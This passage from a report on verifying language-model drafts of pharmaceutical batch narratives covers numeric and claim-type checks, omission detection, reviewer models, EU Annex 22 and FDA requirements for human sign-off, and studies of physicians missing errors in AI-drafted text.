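The remedy is simple in a small table. The software should require the batch number in the sentence to match the row's batch number exactly. If the model labels each number with a token or pointer, that comparison takes one line of code. Alfaqeeh and colleagues similarly advise agent developers to insert values into reports from the result files instead of retyping them.

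### Errors with no wrong digit

Even a check that links every number to the right row will pass these drafts:

- "Excipient lot E-17 caused the fall to 78.6 %."
- "At 78.6 %, batch 41 is within the control limits of 79.5 % and 88.5 %."
- "Batch 41 dissolved 78.6 %, below the lower control limit of 79.5 %."

The first states a cause that nobody has established. The second is false. The third is true but leaves out the decline since batch 38, so a reader could take batch 41 for an isolated bad result and not look for a gradual change in the process. Every number in all three is correct and in the right place.

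The first kind of error is a known problem in drug safety. *Confident but unsupported*, a study of how language models assess liver injury from medicines, warns that an answer can cite valid records and still overstate indirect evidence. The study also describes the opposite mistake, treating a lack of evidence as reassuring. For example, a draft might state that the laboratory instrument was working properly because the source data contain no record of a fault, when nobody had checked it.

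### Rules for words

Comparison words come from a fairly short list, so ordinary software can check many of them. It looks for a word such as "below", "above", "within" or "outside", finds the result and the limit that the word connects, and compares them. Since 78.6 is less than 79.5, "within the control limits" fails. The software should leave harder wordings unverified, such as "did not fall below the limit", which contains "below" but means the opposite, or "stayed in its usual range", which may contain no word on the list.

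A company can also make the model declare what kind of claim it is making. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested this with credit cards. An optimization program chose the best cards for a household's spending, and a language model explained the choice. Along with its prose, the model had to list its claims and state the type, supporting records, names and numbers for each. Software then ran four checks:

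1. Each cited record exists.
2. Each name is on an approved list.
3. Each number is on an approved list.
4. Each type of claim cites the right type of record. A comparison, for example, has to cite a record that names the winner in a spending category.

For batch 41, the fourth check could enforce the rule that only a completed investigation can establish a cause, so the claim "lot E-17 caused the fall" would fail.

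The models failed this check much more often than the number check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no number errors in its 150 first attempts, but 47.9% of its claims failed this check. After it saw the error messages and tried again, 45.7% still failed, and all of those broke the rule about record types. These percentages count claims the software rejected, not false sentences, though in a small test on 25 claims the majority of three human raters agreed with the rule 88% of the time.

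Two gaps remain. The fourth check covers the type of record but not its content. The sentence "batch 41 is within the control limits" could pass by citing the record of the batch's position relative to the limits, even though that record contains the word "below". To catch this, a company would have to add the word comparison described above. The software also checks only what the model declares. In Gupta's study, all three raters rejected one claim that the software had passed, because the prose contained a phrase missing from the model's declaration. A model could similarly write that lot E-17 "slowed" dissolution and pass by declaring the sentence a plain description. Searching the prose for causal words would catch "caused", "due to" and "slowed", but no list will include every way of saying that an excipient caused a problem.

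### Lists of required facts

Since an omission leaves no words to mark, any check for it has to start from the source data. For a routine signal, people can write the list of required facts in advance:

- the result and the limit it crossed
- its position relative to the specification
- the direction of the preceding batches
- any recorded change in materials, equipment or method
- the status of the cause

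If the draft uses pointers, the software only has to confirm that the draft contains a pointer for each item. The third item needs its own named fact, such as "three consecutive falls since batch 38", because finding 83.1 and 78.6 in the draft would not show that it mentions a decline.

Omissions are much harder to find without such a list, as research on medical records shows. Lin (2026) reports in *OmitEHR* that omissions are now the most common failure found in evaluations of model-written summaries of patient records. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested ways of detecting them in clinical notes. In one method, software extracted every fact from a consultation and looked for each one in the note. It extracted about 62 facts per consultation, far more than any real note includes, and flagged 98.7% of the notes that had nothing wrong with them. With a better threshold,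 the same method caught 20.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the clean ones. The best method in the study caught a little over a third of the notes with an omission. A short list that people have chosen for one kind of signal should do much better, because they have already decided which facts matter, which is the hard part in medicine.

Companies could also derive the list from old documents. Lin's system learns from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. It identifies which sentences of a patient's record they tended to include, and flags similar sentences that a new draft leaves out. It costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary. A drug maker with years of old narratives could try the same, but the system would also learn past authors' bad habits. If they rarely mentioned instrument repairs, the system would not flag a draft that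 left them out.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change one fact in the source, such as batch 38's result, and measure how this changes the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged draft. That probability should shift noticeably if the draft reports the decline and barely move if it doesn't. They call the method promising but haven't yet found a way to keep the score steady when only the wording changes.

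### Entailment models

An entailment model classifies whether one text supports a second, contradicts it or does neither. A good one should find that the remark "batch 39 was the first with excipient lot E-17" neither supports nor contradicts "lot E-17 caused the fall". The company could also use the model to find omissions, with the draft as the first text and each required fact as the second. If the draft doesn't support "dissolution has fallen since batch 38", that fact is missing or unclear.

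These models handle paraphrases that a word list would miss, but they can be wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues chose fixed rules for their checker partly because a learned verifier "would itself require verification". There is little evidence on how well these models would work on narratives about process data. Gupta, whose task is one of the closest, did not test them.

### A second language model

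A general language model can check for all three kinds of error at once and explain what it flags. Kasner and colleagues found that, on tasks such as marking errors in generated text, models agreed only moderately with human annotators but made mistakes at about the same rate as skilled crowdworkers.

Gupta asked GPT-4o to choose the more useful of two explanations of the same credit-card result, without showing it the evidence. It chose the explanation listed first in 83% of 300 calls, and it changed its verdict on 66% of the pairs when the order was reversed. It also tended to prefer explanations from models that had not received the full evidence. A reviewer model for batch 41 should therefore have the source data and a narrow task, such as "List every statement about a cause and quote the item that establishes it," because asking whether the narrative is good could lead it to reward fluency.

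Reviewing a draft with a different model from the one that wrote it may catch more errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 model-written pieces of code, tutorials and scripts with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote them, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than a different model. A cheaper model from another developer did no better than the original model. The comparison is tentative because the study has one author and the raw output of the same-model reviews no longer exists.

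Even the mixed pair missed more than four in ten errors, and different models make some of the same mistakes. Song cites an analysis of over 350 models in which, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If one model attributes the fall to the new excipient lot, a second model trained on similar investigation reports may accept that explanation too.

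### Drug names in safety reports

Hakim and colleagues built checks on the words, rather than the numbers, in drug-safety narratives translated from Japanese (*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*). They based these checks on the idea of a "never event", an error so serious that the system must rule it out completely, such as a drug name the model made up.

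The main check is a fixed rule. Software uses dictionaries to find every drug name in the Japanese source and the English narrative, treating brand and generic names as equivalent. If a name appears in only one of the two texts, the case goes to a person or to further processing. The rule can therefore catch missing or invented drugs.

Hakim and colleagues tested the rule on 20 of the 210 cases that drug-safety experts had reviewed, and it caught every invented drug name the experts had identified. This is encouraging, but 20 cases are too few to show that the rule catches every error. Even if each case had contained one invented name, a perfect score would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 86%. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, classes the group's work as a position paper.

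The rule missed some misspelled drug names, particularly when the narrative also contained the correct spelling. It worked less well for side effects, where many terms failed to match even in the human translations, possibly because side effects often have everyday names. Like a presence check, it also misses swapped drugs. If a report names one drug as the suspect and another as one the patient was already taking, a narrative that swaps them still contains the right names.

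These gaps matter because the narratives had many other errors. The experts found wrong dates or times in 64% of them and judged only 35% clinically accurate. With error rates this high, a reviewer can conclude little from a pass on one narrow check. The model was small and is now old, so current models should do better.

The other two checks measured uncertainty. One compared each incoming document with known case reports and flagged those that looked different, such as encyclopedia articles. It separated the two groups fairly well, though not completely. The other highlighted words in the narrative that the model had been uncertain about, so that reviewers could concentrate on them. But on average, the clinically accurate narratives had higher uncertainty scores than the inaccurate ones. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been more confident about the cases it was more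 likely to get wrong. If so, reviewers who read only the highlighted words would have been likely to miss errors.

### "Not verified" does not mean "false"

An uncertified number may still be right. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the checker left 126 real claims uncertified, and 80 of them were traceable. A reviewer who deleted every uncertified number would have removed more correct numbers than wrong ones.

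Still, about 37% of the uncertified claims were unsupported, compared with 8% of the certified ones. That is a good reason to read the uncertified claims first, but not to reject them.

Some correct numbers fail the check because they are formatted differently. Gupta's software compared numbers as text, so it rejected 2400.0 where the approved list had 2400.00. It then showed the user only the claims that passed. After one round of corrections, nearly a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's explanations had no claims left.

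Deleting unverified text is especially risky in a regulated record because it can create omissions. Suppose the model writes that batch 41 is "below the lower control limit of 79.50 %", and the software removes the clause because its list has 79.5. A reader of the remaining text learns that the batch dissolved 78.6 % and met its specification, but not that it set off an alarm. The software should keep the clause and mark it for the reviewer.

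People who annotate generated text also keep these cases apart. The protocol of Song and colleagues, who tested models on descriptions of data, has separate categories for incorrect facts, statements that nobody can check and misleading statements. For a numeric check, each verdict calls for a different response:

| Verdict | What the check has established | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
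| Matched | The number agrees with the item linked to it | Read the sentence for wrong comparisons, unsupported causes and omissions |
| Mismatched | The text and the source data differ | Find out which of them is wrong |
| Unverified | Too little to decide | Find the source or do the calculation, then decide |

The company should also word its labels to cover only what was checked. "Number matches source" is accurate for the 78.6 in "lot E-17 lowered dissolution to 78.6 %". A label that read "verified" would seem to also cover the claim that lot E-17 caused the drop.

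## What must the person who signs do, and what do regulators require?

When the batch 41 draft reaches a reviewer, software has already checked its numbers against the source data and marked the ones it could not verify. Someone must still decide whether the text may become a record. European and US law assign that kind of decision to different people, and neither has much detailed guidance on how to review a language model's work.

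### Who may sign

The term "qualified person" is confusing because "Qualified Person" is also a legal title in the European Union. Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines, requires each manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person, who certifies that the company made and tested each batch according to the law and the medicine's licence. It also requires the licence holder to have a person responsible for drug safety, who runs the holder's system for collecting and assessing reports of side effects. The European Parliament has approved a successor to the directive, but most of the new rules will not apply until 24 months after they enter into force, according to Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026).

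US rules have no equivalent of the Qualified Person. They make the quality unit responsible, and the company chooses who in the unit signs.

| Role | Decides | Part in the batch 41 narrative |
|---|---|---|
| EU Qualified Person | Whether to certify a batch | May rely on the narrative when certifying batch 41 |
| EU person responsible for drug safety | How the company monitors side effects | None, unless patients report a problem |
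| US quality unit | Whether to approve procedures, specifications, records and batches | Reviews the record and any investigation |
| Staff with "adequate qualification and training" (EU draft) | Whether a language model's output suits its purpose | Reviews the draft |

The last role comes from *Annex 22*, the EU's draft rules on AI, on which the European Commission consulted jointly with PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates. The draft sets a standard of ability and doesn't require a title. A chemist who knows how this tablet dissolves could meet the standard, while a Qualified Person with no experience of dissolution testing might not.

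A narrative may therefore need two people, a chemist to judge the proposed cause and a member of the quality unit to approve the record. The company should specify in writing who does what, or each may assume the other has opened the laboratory result.

### Working through the batch 41 draft

Suppose the model has written this:

"Batch 41 dissolved 78.6 %, below the lower control limit of 79.5 % but above the specification minimum of 75 %. Dissolution has fallen by 4.5 percentage points since batch 38. Excipient lot E-17, first used in batch 39, caused the fall."

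After every number passes the numeric check, the reviewer still has to open the source, test each claim, judge the proposed cause, make a decision, give reasons for it and sign.

To check the source, the reviewer should open the laboratory's original result for batch 41 and the approved versions of both limits, because the numeric check can't reveal a typing error in the table that the model received.

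The next step is to go through the draft claim by claim:

| Claim | Where to look | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 41 dissolved 78.6 % | Original laboratory result | Correct |
| This is below the control limit of 79.5 % | Approved control limits | Correct |
| This is above the minimum of 75 % | Specification | Correct |
| Dissolution has fallen by 4.5 points since batch 38 | Results for batches 38 to 41 | Correct |
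| Batch 39 was the first with lot E-17 | Batch production records | Correct |
| Lot E-17 caused the fall | Completed investigation | None exists |

The reviewer could strike out the last claim, but the data also give some evidence against it. A new ingredient lot would normally cause one drop, at batch 39, after which results would stay roughly level. Instead, dissolution fell by 1.2, 1.2 and then 2.1 percentage points. That looks more like a gradually worsening problem, such as a worn part in the tablet press or a drifting instrument.

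This is only a hint. Batches normally vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the difference between two batches has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). None of the three falls is unusual by itself. An excipient that absorbs moisture in storage could also get steadily worse. The reviewer should confirm that batches 40 and 41 contained lot E-17, because the table lists it only for batch 39.

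Measuring some stored tablets from batch 38 again would be a useful test. If they now give 80 % instead of 83.1 %, the instrument is a likely cause, although some tablets also dissolve more slowly as they age.

The reviewer then chooses one of four dispositions:

| Disposition | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Accept | Every claim has support and no required fact is missing |
| Correct | The reviewer can fix the faults from the source data |
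| Reject | The source data are wrong, or a new draft would be quicker than repairs |
| Send for investigation | The existing data cannot settle a question that the record should answer |

Correcting the last sentence would make this draft true but leave the fall unexplained. The reviewer should refer the fall for investigation and, in the meantime, replace the sentence with "The data do not establish the cause." Deciding what to do with the draft is separate from deciding whether the company may sell batch 41, even if the same person makes both decisions.

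The reviewer's recorded reasons should be specific enough for a stranger to follow. An inspector who read "Reviewed and edited" three years later would learn almost nothing from it. A better entry is: "Removed the claim that lot E-17 caused the fall, because no investigation supports it. Check the instrument, the tablet press and other products containing the lot."

The software should check the edited text again before anyone signs it. Part 11, the US rules on electronic records, requires a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as authorship, review or approval. Someone who approves a model's draft takes responsibility for every sentence in it, including those the model wrote.

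### What to keep

Neither the US manufacturing rules nor the EU's current GMP guide mentions prompts or model versions. The existing rules cover parts of the file, and the rest has to come from good practice.

| Item | For batch 41 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The exact table that the model received | The law requires the test results; keeping the table as sent is good practice |
| Model version and settings | The model's full name, version and settings | Good practice |
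| Prompt | The complete instructions | Good practice |
| Draft | The model's text before any edits | Good practice, and possibly a legal duty if the company's system treats drafts as records |
| Check result | The verdict for each number and the version of the checking software | Good practice |
| Edits | Who changed what, and when | Legal requirement for electronic records |
| Disposition and signature | The decision, its reasons and the approval | The law requires the approval, and the conclusions and follow-up of an investigation; reasons for smaller edits are good practice |

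By law, edits must be recorded in an audit trail, an automatic log of changes. The two main rules are Part 11 and Annex 11, the EU's guidance on computer systems. According to Narrativa (2026), a software vendor, Part 11 requires secure, computer-generated logs with the time of each action, and Annex 11 requires companies to review such logs regularly.

Saving the draft matters more than being able to rerun the model, because the company must keep the record for years and the developer may withdraw the model in that time. Even a model that always returns the same output for the same input helps little without the saved details. Scilife, another vendor, lists the input, output, model version, configuration and audit trail as the evidence needed to reconstruct what happened.

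A complete file doesn't prove that anyone read the draft carefully. Narrativa points out that a name, an approval and a timestamp establish only that someone took part. Comparing the draft with the final text shows what the reviewer changed, but if nothing changed, the draft may have needed no changes or the reviewer may not have read it.

### The EU's draft Annex 22

The EU's GMP guide has no rules in force specifically for AI. In July 2025, the Commission and PIC/S put out for consultation a draft Annex 22 that would add them for critical applications, defined in the draft as those with direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

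In such applications, the draft allows only models that are static, meaning they don't keep learning during use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs give identical outputs. It explicitly excludes generative AI and language models from critical uses. A developer can make a language model's output much more repeatable by having it always choose the most probable next word, but this wording would still exclude the model. Repeatability also has limited value here, since a perfectly repeatable model could wrongly name lot E-17 as the cause every time.

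In non-critical uses, trained staff must always take responsibility for making sure that a language model's output suits its purpose. The company "may" also apply the rest of the annex where it fits. Three clauses would be especially useful for narratives:

- Clause 3.3 covers models that supply input for a person's decision when the company has reduced its testing of the model. The company must describe the person's responsibility, and monitor their training and consistency "like any other manual process".
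- Clause 10.5 covers the same situation and requires the company to keep records of the review. Depending on the risk and on how well the company has tested the model, this may mean reviewing or testing every output.
- Clause 4.3 requires the acceptance criteria for a model to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes the first two clauses as a trade. The company tests the model less, and in return its reviewers become a documented and monitored part of the process. He considers the requirement for reviewers harder to meet, because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

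He also gives an example of an error that reviewing every output did not catch. A client used an AI tool to classify deviations by risk, and the quality team approved each classification. Months later, a comparison between sites showed that the tool had rated all of one site's deviations medium or low risk. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the tool gave low scores to deviations that lacked familiar words such as "sterile". Some of them should have been rated high-risk, but each classification had looked plausible to the person approving it.

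A model that drafts narratives could fail in the same way. If it attributed every decline to a new ingredient lot, each draft might look reasonable, and a reviewer would see the pattern only in a list of the causes proposed over a whole year.

Clause 4.3 means the company has to know how often its own staff make mistakes. Suppose 5 % of the narratives people write at a site contain a serious error. To show with 95 % confidence that the model's error rate is below that, the site would need 59 test drafts with no serious errors, because 0.95^59 ≈ 0.05. If one draft had a serious error, the site would need 93 drafts in total. Even a model with a true error rate of 2 % would produce 59 clean drafts only about 30 % of the time, so a site that runs a small trial could easily reject a model that is better than its staff.

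### Is explaining a signal a critical use?

The draft gives no example close enough to settle whether explaining a signal counts as critical. It rules out language models for critical tasks but otherwise lets the company use one with trained reviewers.

One argument for calling this use of the model non-critical is that the narrative does not change the test result, which determines whether the tablets in Batch 41 meet their specification. The model writes after the measurement, and a person decides what to do next. If the draft were nonsense, the reviewer would delete it and the tablets would be unchanged.

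But the definition also includes data integrity, and a narrative is itself a regulated record, so a false sentence harms the record directly even if the tablets are unaffected. The explanation also affects what the company does next, such as whether it checks the instrument whose results decide if later batches pass. Under Annex 16, the EU's guidance on batch certification, investigations into unusual trends should be far enough along to support certification before the Qualified Person certifies a batch.

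Having a reviewer probably doesn't make the use non-critical. Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 cover models that advise a human decision-maker, and the document they are in applies to critical applications, so the drafters evidently expected some uses to remain critical even when a person makes the decision.

The most defensible approach is for the company to let the model restate results and compare them with limits, but leave naming a cause to the investigator. Restating and comparing can reasonably count as non-critical if software verifies the values and a person reads the text. Naming a cause is much closer to a critical use. An inspector could still object that both parts of the work end up in the same record.

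Fixed templates would avoid most of this problem. The draft covers models that acquired their abilities through training and excludes software that people program explicitly. Under that wording, a program that inserts values from the table into approved sentences would fall under the ordinary rules for computer systems. That should hold even if a language model helped write the program, as long as people tested it and the model plays no part when it runs.

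### A ban or a risk-based rule?

Drug companies want regulators to base AI rules on the risk of each use. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, has called for risk-based guidance on AI. Industry representatives made a similar request at a June 2026 meeting that the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) summarized, asking for practical rules on AI in clinical development that would keep requirements in proportion to risk. Regulators accept the general idea. FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* lists a risk-based approach among the ten principles that the US and European agencies agreed on.

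For batch 41, a blanket exclusion treats "78.6 % is below 79.5 %" and "lot E-17 caused the fall" as equally dangerous in a critical record, although software can verify only the first. It would also require a company's staff to write the drafts even if the company had shown that its model made fewer errors than they did.

EMA has reopened the question in response to these arguments. According to its *Good manufacturing practice*, the consultation suggested support for allowing language models, and the agency held a workshop on possible safeguards on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned industry association representatives to lead all six topics on the open first day, including human oversight and accountability.

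EMA's questions to the experts show why regulators are cautious. It asked how reliably safeguards can prevent or detect invented data, and what happens when a safeguard fails. It was particularly concerned with uses where a fault is hard to detect but could seriously affect patients. Other questions covered safeguards that stop working after a model update and those that run on a supplier's computers, beyond the manufacturer's control. EMA also asked whether some critical decisions should remain off limits whatever safeguards and human oversight a company uses.

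A sensible compromise would be to restrict particular decisions instead of a whole technology. A rule could let a language model phrase verified facts but forbid it to establish a cause. Regulators would need evidence that companies can keep these tasks separate, since a model's text can imply a cause without using the word "cause".

The timetable for Annex 22 has slipped. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and in February 2026 EMA expected a final text by the end of the year, according to Pharmaceutical Online. By June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on data and AI put planned publication in early 2027. The annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026, when Pharmaceutical Online published Bhandari's article. EMA expects the workshop to produce a report, but companies can't yet rely on the exclusion being either kept or removed.

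### Drug safety and the EU AI Act

Guidance on AI in drug safety is at an earlier stage. EMA plans to publish it as a set of questions and answers, which it can extend as new cases come up, and expects to open a public consultation in the second quarter of 2027. It surveyed regulators and companies about what to cover, and human oversight ranked as the most critical topic in the early results. Industry also asked EMA to explain how to validate and monitor models, and what drug-safety inspectors will expect. Until EMA publishes the guidance, a company that uses a model for case narratives has to work from the general rules.

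Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027, according to ServisBOT's *What the EU AI Act Article 14 Demands of Human AI Systems*.

The clause probably doesn't apply to the batch 41 narrative. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes areas such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, but not drafting manufacturing records. It does include AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance, so if the company used AI to score its reviewers, that system could be high-risk.

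### The Purolea letter

FDA's warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dated 2 April, concerns a company that let AI agents write its specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA expected the company to check that these documents were accurate and complied with CGMP. The letter followed a three-day inspection in Michigan in October 2025.

The letter cites these rules on documents and oversight:

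| Rule in Title 21 of the federal regulations | What FDA found |
|---|---|
| 211.22(c) | Purolea did not review the documents that AI generated |
| 211.22(a) | The quality unit did not ensure review of batch records before release |
| 211.22(d) | The quality unit did not ensure that staff established or followed procedures |
| 211.100 | Purolea lacked adequate production controls and sold products without first validating its process |

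Validating a process means showing that it reliably makes a product that meets its specification. The AI agent did not mention this requirement. This kind of omission is the most damaging because even careful proofreading of the agent's text would not have revealed it, so someone at the company had to know the rules independently.

The inspectors also saw insects and filth, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes and had not properly tested ingredients at risk of a contamination that has caused fatal poisonings. Because AI was only one of many problems, the letter is weak evidence of how FDA would treat a well-run factory with one careless narrative.

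Such cases are rare so far. For *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026), Global Key Solutions searched FDA's warning letters and a separate database of inspection documents, and analysed five documents that mentioned AI. In each, AI was one of eight or nine observations, alongside more serious violations. The firm sells access to a regulatory database, but it concluded that press coverage has exaggerated the trend. Earlier warning letters about AI dealt with whether the AI product was a medical device, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026).

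### How much review is enough?

FDA told Purolea that if it resumes production and uses AI for CGMP work, any output must be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of its quality unit. This is broader than the violation of section 211.22(c), which concerns procedures and specifications, because "any output" would also include the batch 41 narrative.

A warning letter is addressed to one company and doesn't create a general rule. But *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Michael Davis, acting director of FDA's drug centre, later said more generally that an expert from the quality unit must review and authorize any AI output before a company acts on it. The letter requires the reviewer to have authority, and Davis added that the reviewer must be an expert.

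DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) notes that FDA allows companies to use AI for CGMP work but expects them to validate it for that purpose and document the validation. It is unclear whether good validation would allow a company to review less. National Law Review considers a "reasonable basis" standard, under which companies would review less as a tool proved more reliable. It argues that without clear guidance, quality staff have little reason to cut back, because FDA could hold them responsible for what they miss. Experts had already asked FDA in December 2025 to clarify its approach to language models in drug development and manufacturing, according to Eglovitch's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity on its approach* (2025).

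Reviewers have time to read every draft of a control-chart narrative. A site with 200 narratives a year that spends 20 minutes on each needs about 67 hours, less than two working weeks. The earlier rough estimate was eight faulty drafts a year. A reviewer who read only every tenth draft would expect to see about one of them, and the other seven would go into the records unread. The time saved is too small to justify letting those errors through. The calculation would be different for a system that produced thousands of texts a day.

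Deciding how deeply to review each draft is harder. It seems reasonable to spend less time on values that software inserted from the source data, and more on causes, omissions and the original laboratory result. This would still meet the demand that a person review every output, while putting more effort where the risk is higher. Neither FDA's letter nor the EU draft sets a minimum time per draft or a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

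Regulators would find it difficult to set one. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the same difficulty under the AI Act. Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real reviewers take a lot of resources because people oversee AI in many different settings. A reviewer could tick every box on a form for batch 41 and still approve the sentence that blames lot E-17.

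## Do reviewers catch errors in fluent generated prose?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether quality staff catch errors in narratives about statistical signals. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where doctors edit a language model's text or act on its advice. In the best-known experiment, they missed about two errors in three. Whether a reviewer of the batch 41 draft would do as badly depends on why the doctors missed the errors. Researchers have tested only some of the proposed reasons.

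### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 invented patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. The physicians worked at 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Four of the replies contained an error, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors.

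| Error in the reply | What it takes to notice it | Rough equivalent for batch 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled medication name | Careful reading | A mistyped lot number |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowing the current advice | A control limit from an old version of the procedure |
| No mention that the symptoms might mean a blood clot | Medical knowledge | No mention that dissolution has fallen since batch 38 |
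| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, taken for a stomach bug | Medical knowledge | A plausible but wrong cause |

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the four faulty replies. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Five noticed the error in the reply about a sick child.

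Between 35 and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty reply unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four physicians per reply must have edited the text and left the error in. They would have looked diligent in a log of edits, so a company that judges its reviewers by how often they change a draft could mistake reviewers who miss errors for careful ones.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use. Reviewers' confidence in a drafting tool is therefore poor evidence that they are catching its errors.

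The sample is small, so if 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true miss rate among similar physicians could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The study tested only four errors, which is a more serious limit, because four others might have given quite different results. The study also had no group that wrote replies from scratch. Some of the physicians who accepted the draft's diagnosis of a stomach bug might have made the same diagnosis on their own, in which case the draft did not cause the error, though the review still failed to stop it.

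### Edited text stays close to the draft

In an earlier simulation, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) compared doctors' own replies to patient messages with GPT-4 replies the doctors had edited (*The effect of using a large language model*, *The Lancet Digital Health*). GPT-4 invented 100 messages from cancer patients, and an oncologist made them more realistic. Six radiation oncologists first answered 26 messages each as they normally would. In the next stage, they each edited GPT-4's replies to 26 messages until they considered them fit to send.

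| | Doctors' own replies | GPT-4 drafts | Edited drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in words | 34 | 169 | 160 |
| Agreement between doctors on content (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.10 | – | 0.52 |

The edited replies were similar to the drafts in length and did not differ significantly from them in content, but their content differed clearly from that of the replies doctors wrote unaided. The drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell patients to come in or to say what the doctor would do next, and more likely to offer background information and self-care advice. Chen and colleagues conclude that doctors may adopt the model's assessment instead of using its text to express their own.

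This experiment had no planted errors, so it can't show how many the doctors missed. In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), they judged that the unedited draft carried a risk of severe harm, and in one a risk of death, usually because the draft had misjudged the case's urgency. The similarity could be partly harmless, since a busy doctor has no reason to delete 100 words of sound advice. All the doctors wrote their own replies before they edited any drafts, so practice or fatigue may have contributed to the difference.

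The rise in agreement is a concern for any company that uses two reviewers. If a chemist and a member of the quality unit both accept the sentence "excipient lot E-17 caused the fall", they may agree because they read the same sentence. Their agreement would be better evidence for the claim if one of them had looked at the results before seeing the draft.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 that provides the strongest evidence that a model's errors change people's decisions. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o for each. Half of them were offered recommendations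 without errors, while the other half were offered six recommendations of which three contained errors the researchers had inserted deliberately.

| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages probably understate the effect of a single error. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the difference on the other three would be about twice the overall difference. Participants could also choose whether to consult the model, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that roughly 70% did.

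Every physician in the trial could consult the model, so the results compare wrong advice with right advice. They don't show that the physicians would have done better without the model. A follow-up trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave both groups three faulty recommendations to test a remedy, so it doesn't show this either.

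Other work does include an unaided baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than at baseline. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but made no difference to specialists. Much of the benefit disappeared when the model's answers were biased.

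Expertise helps, though not enough. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions for the first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
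|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. Each suggestion was just a category, with no prose. People can therefore accept a machine's error without fluent writing to persuade them, though fluent writing may make them more likely to accept it.

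### Persuasive wrong answers

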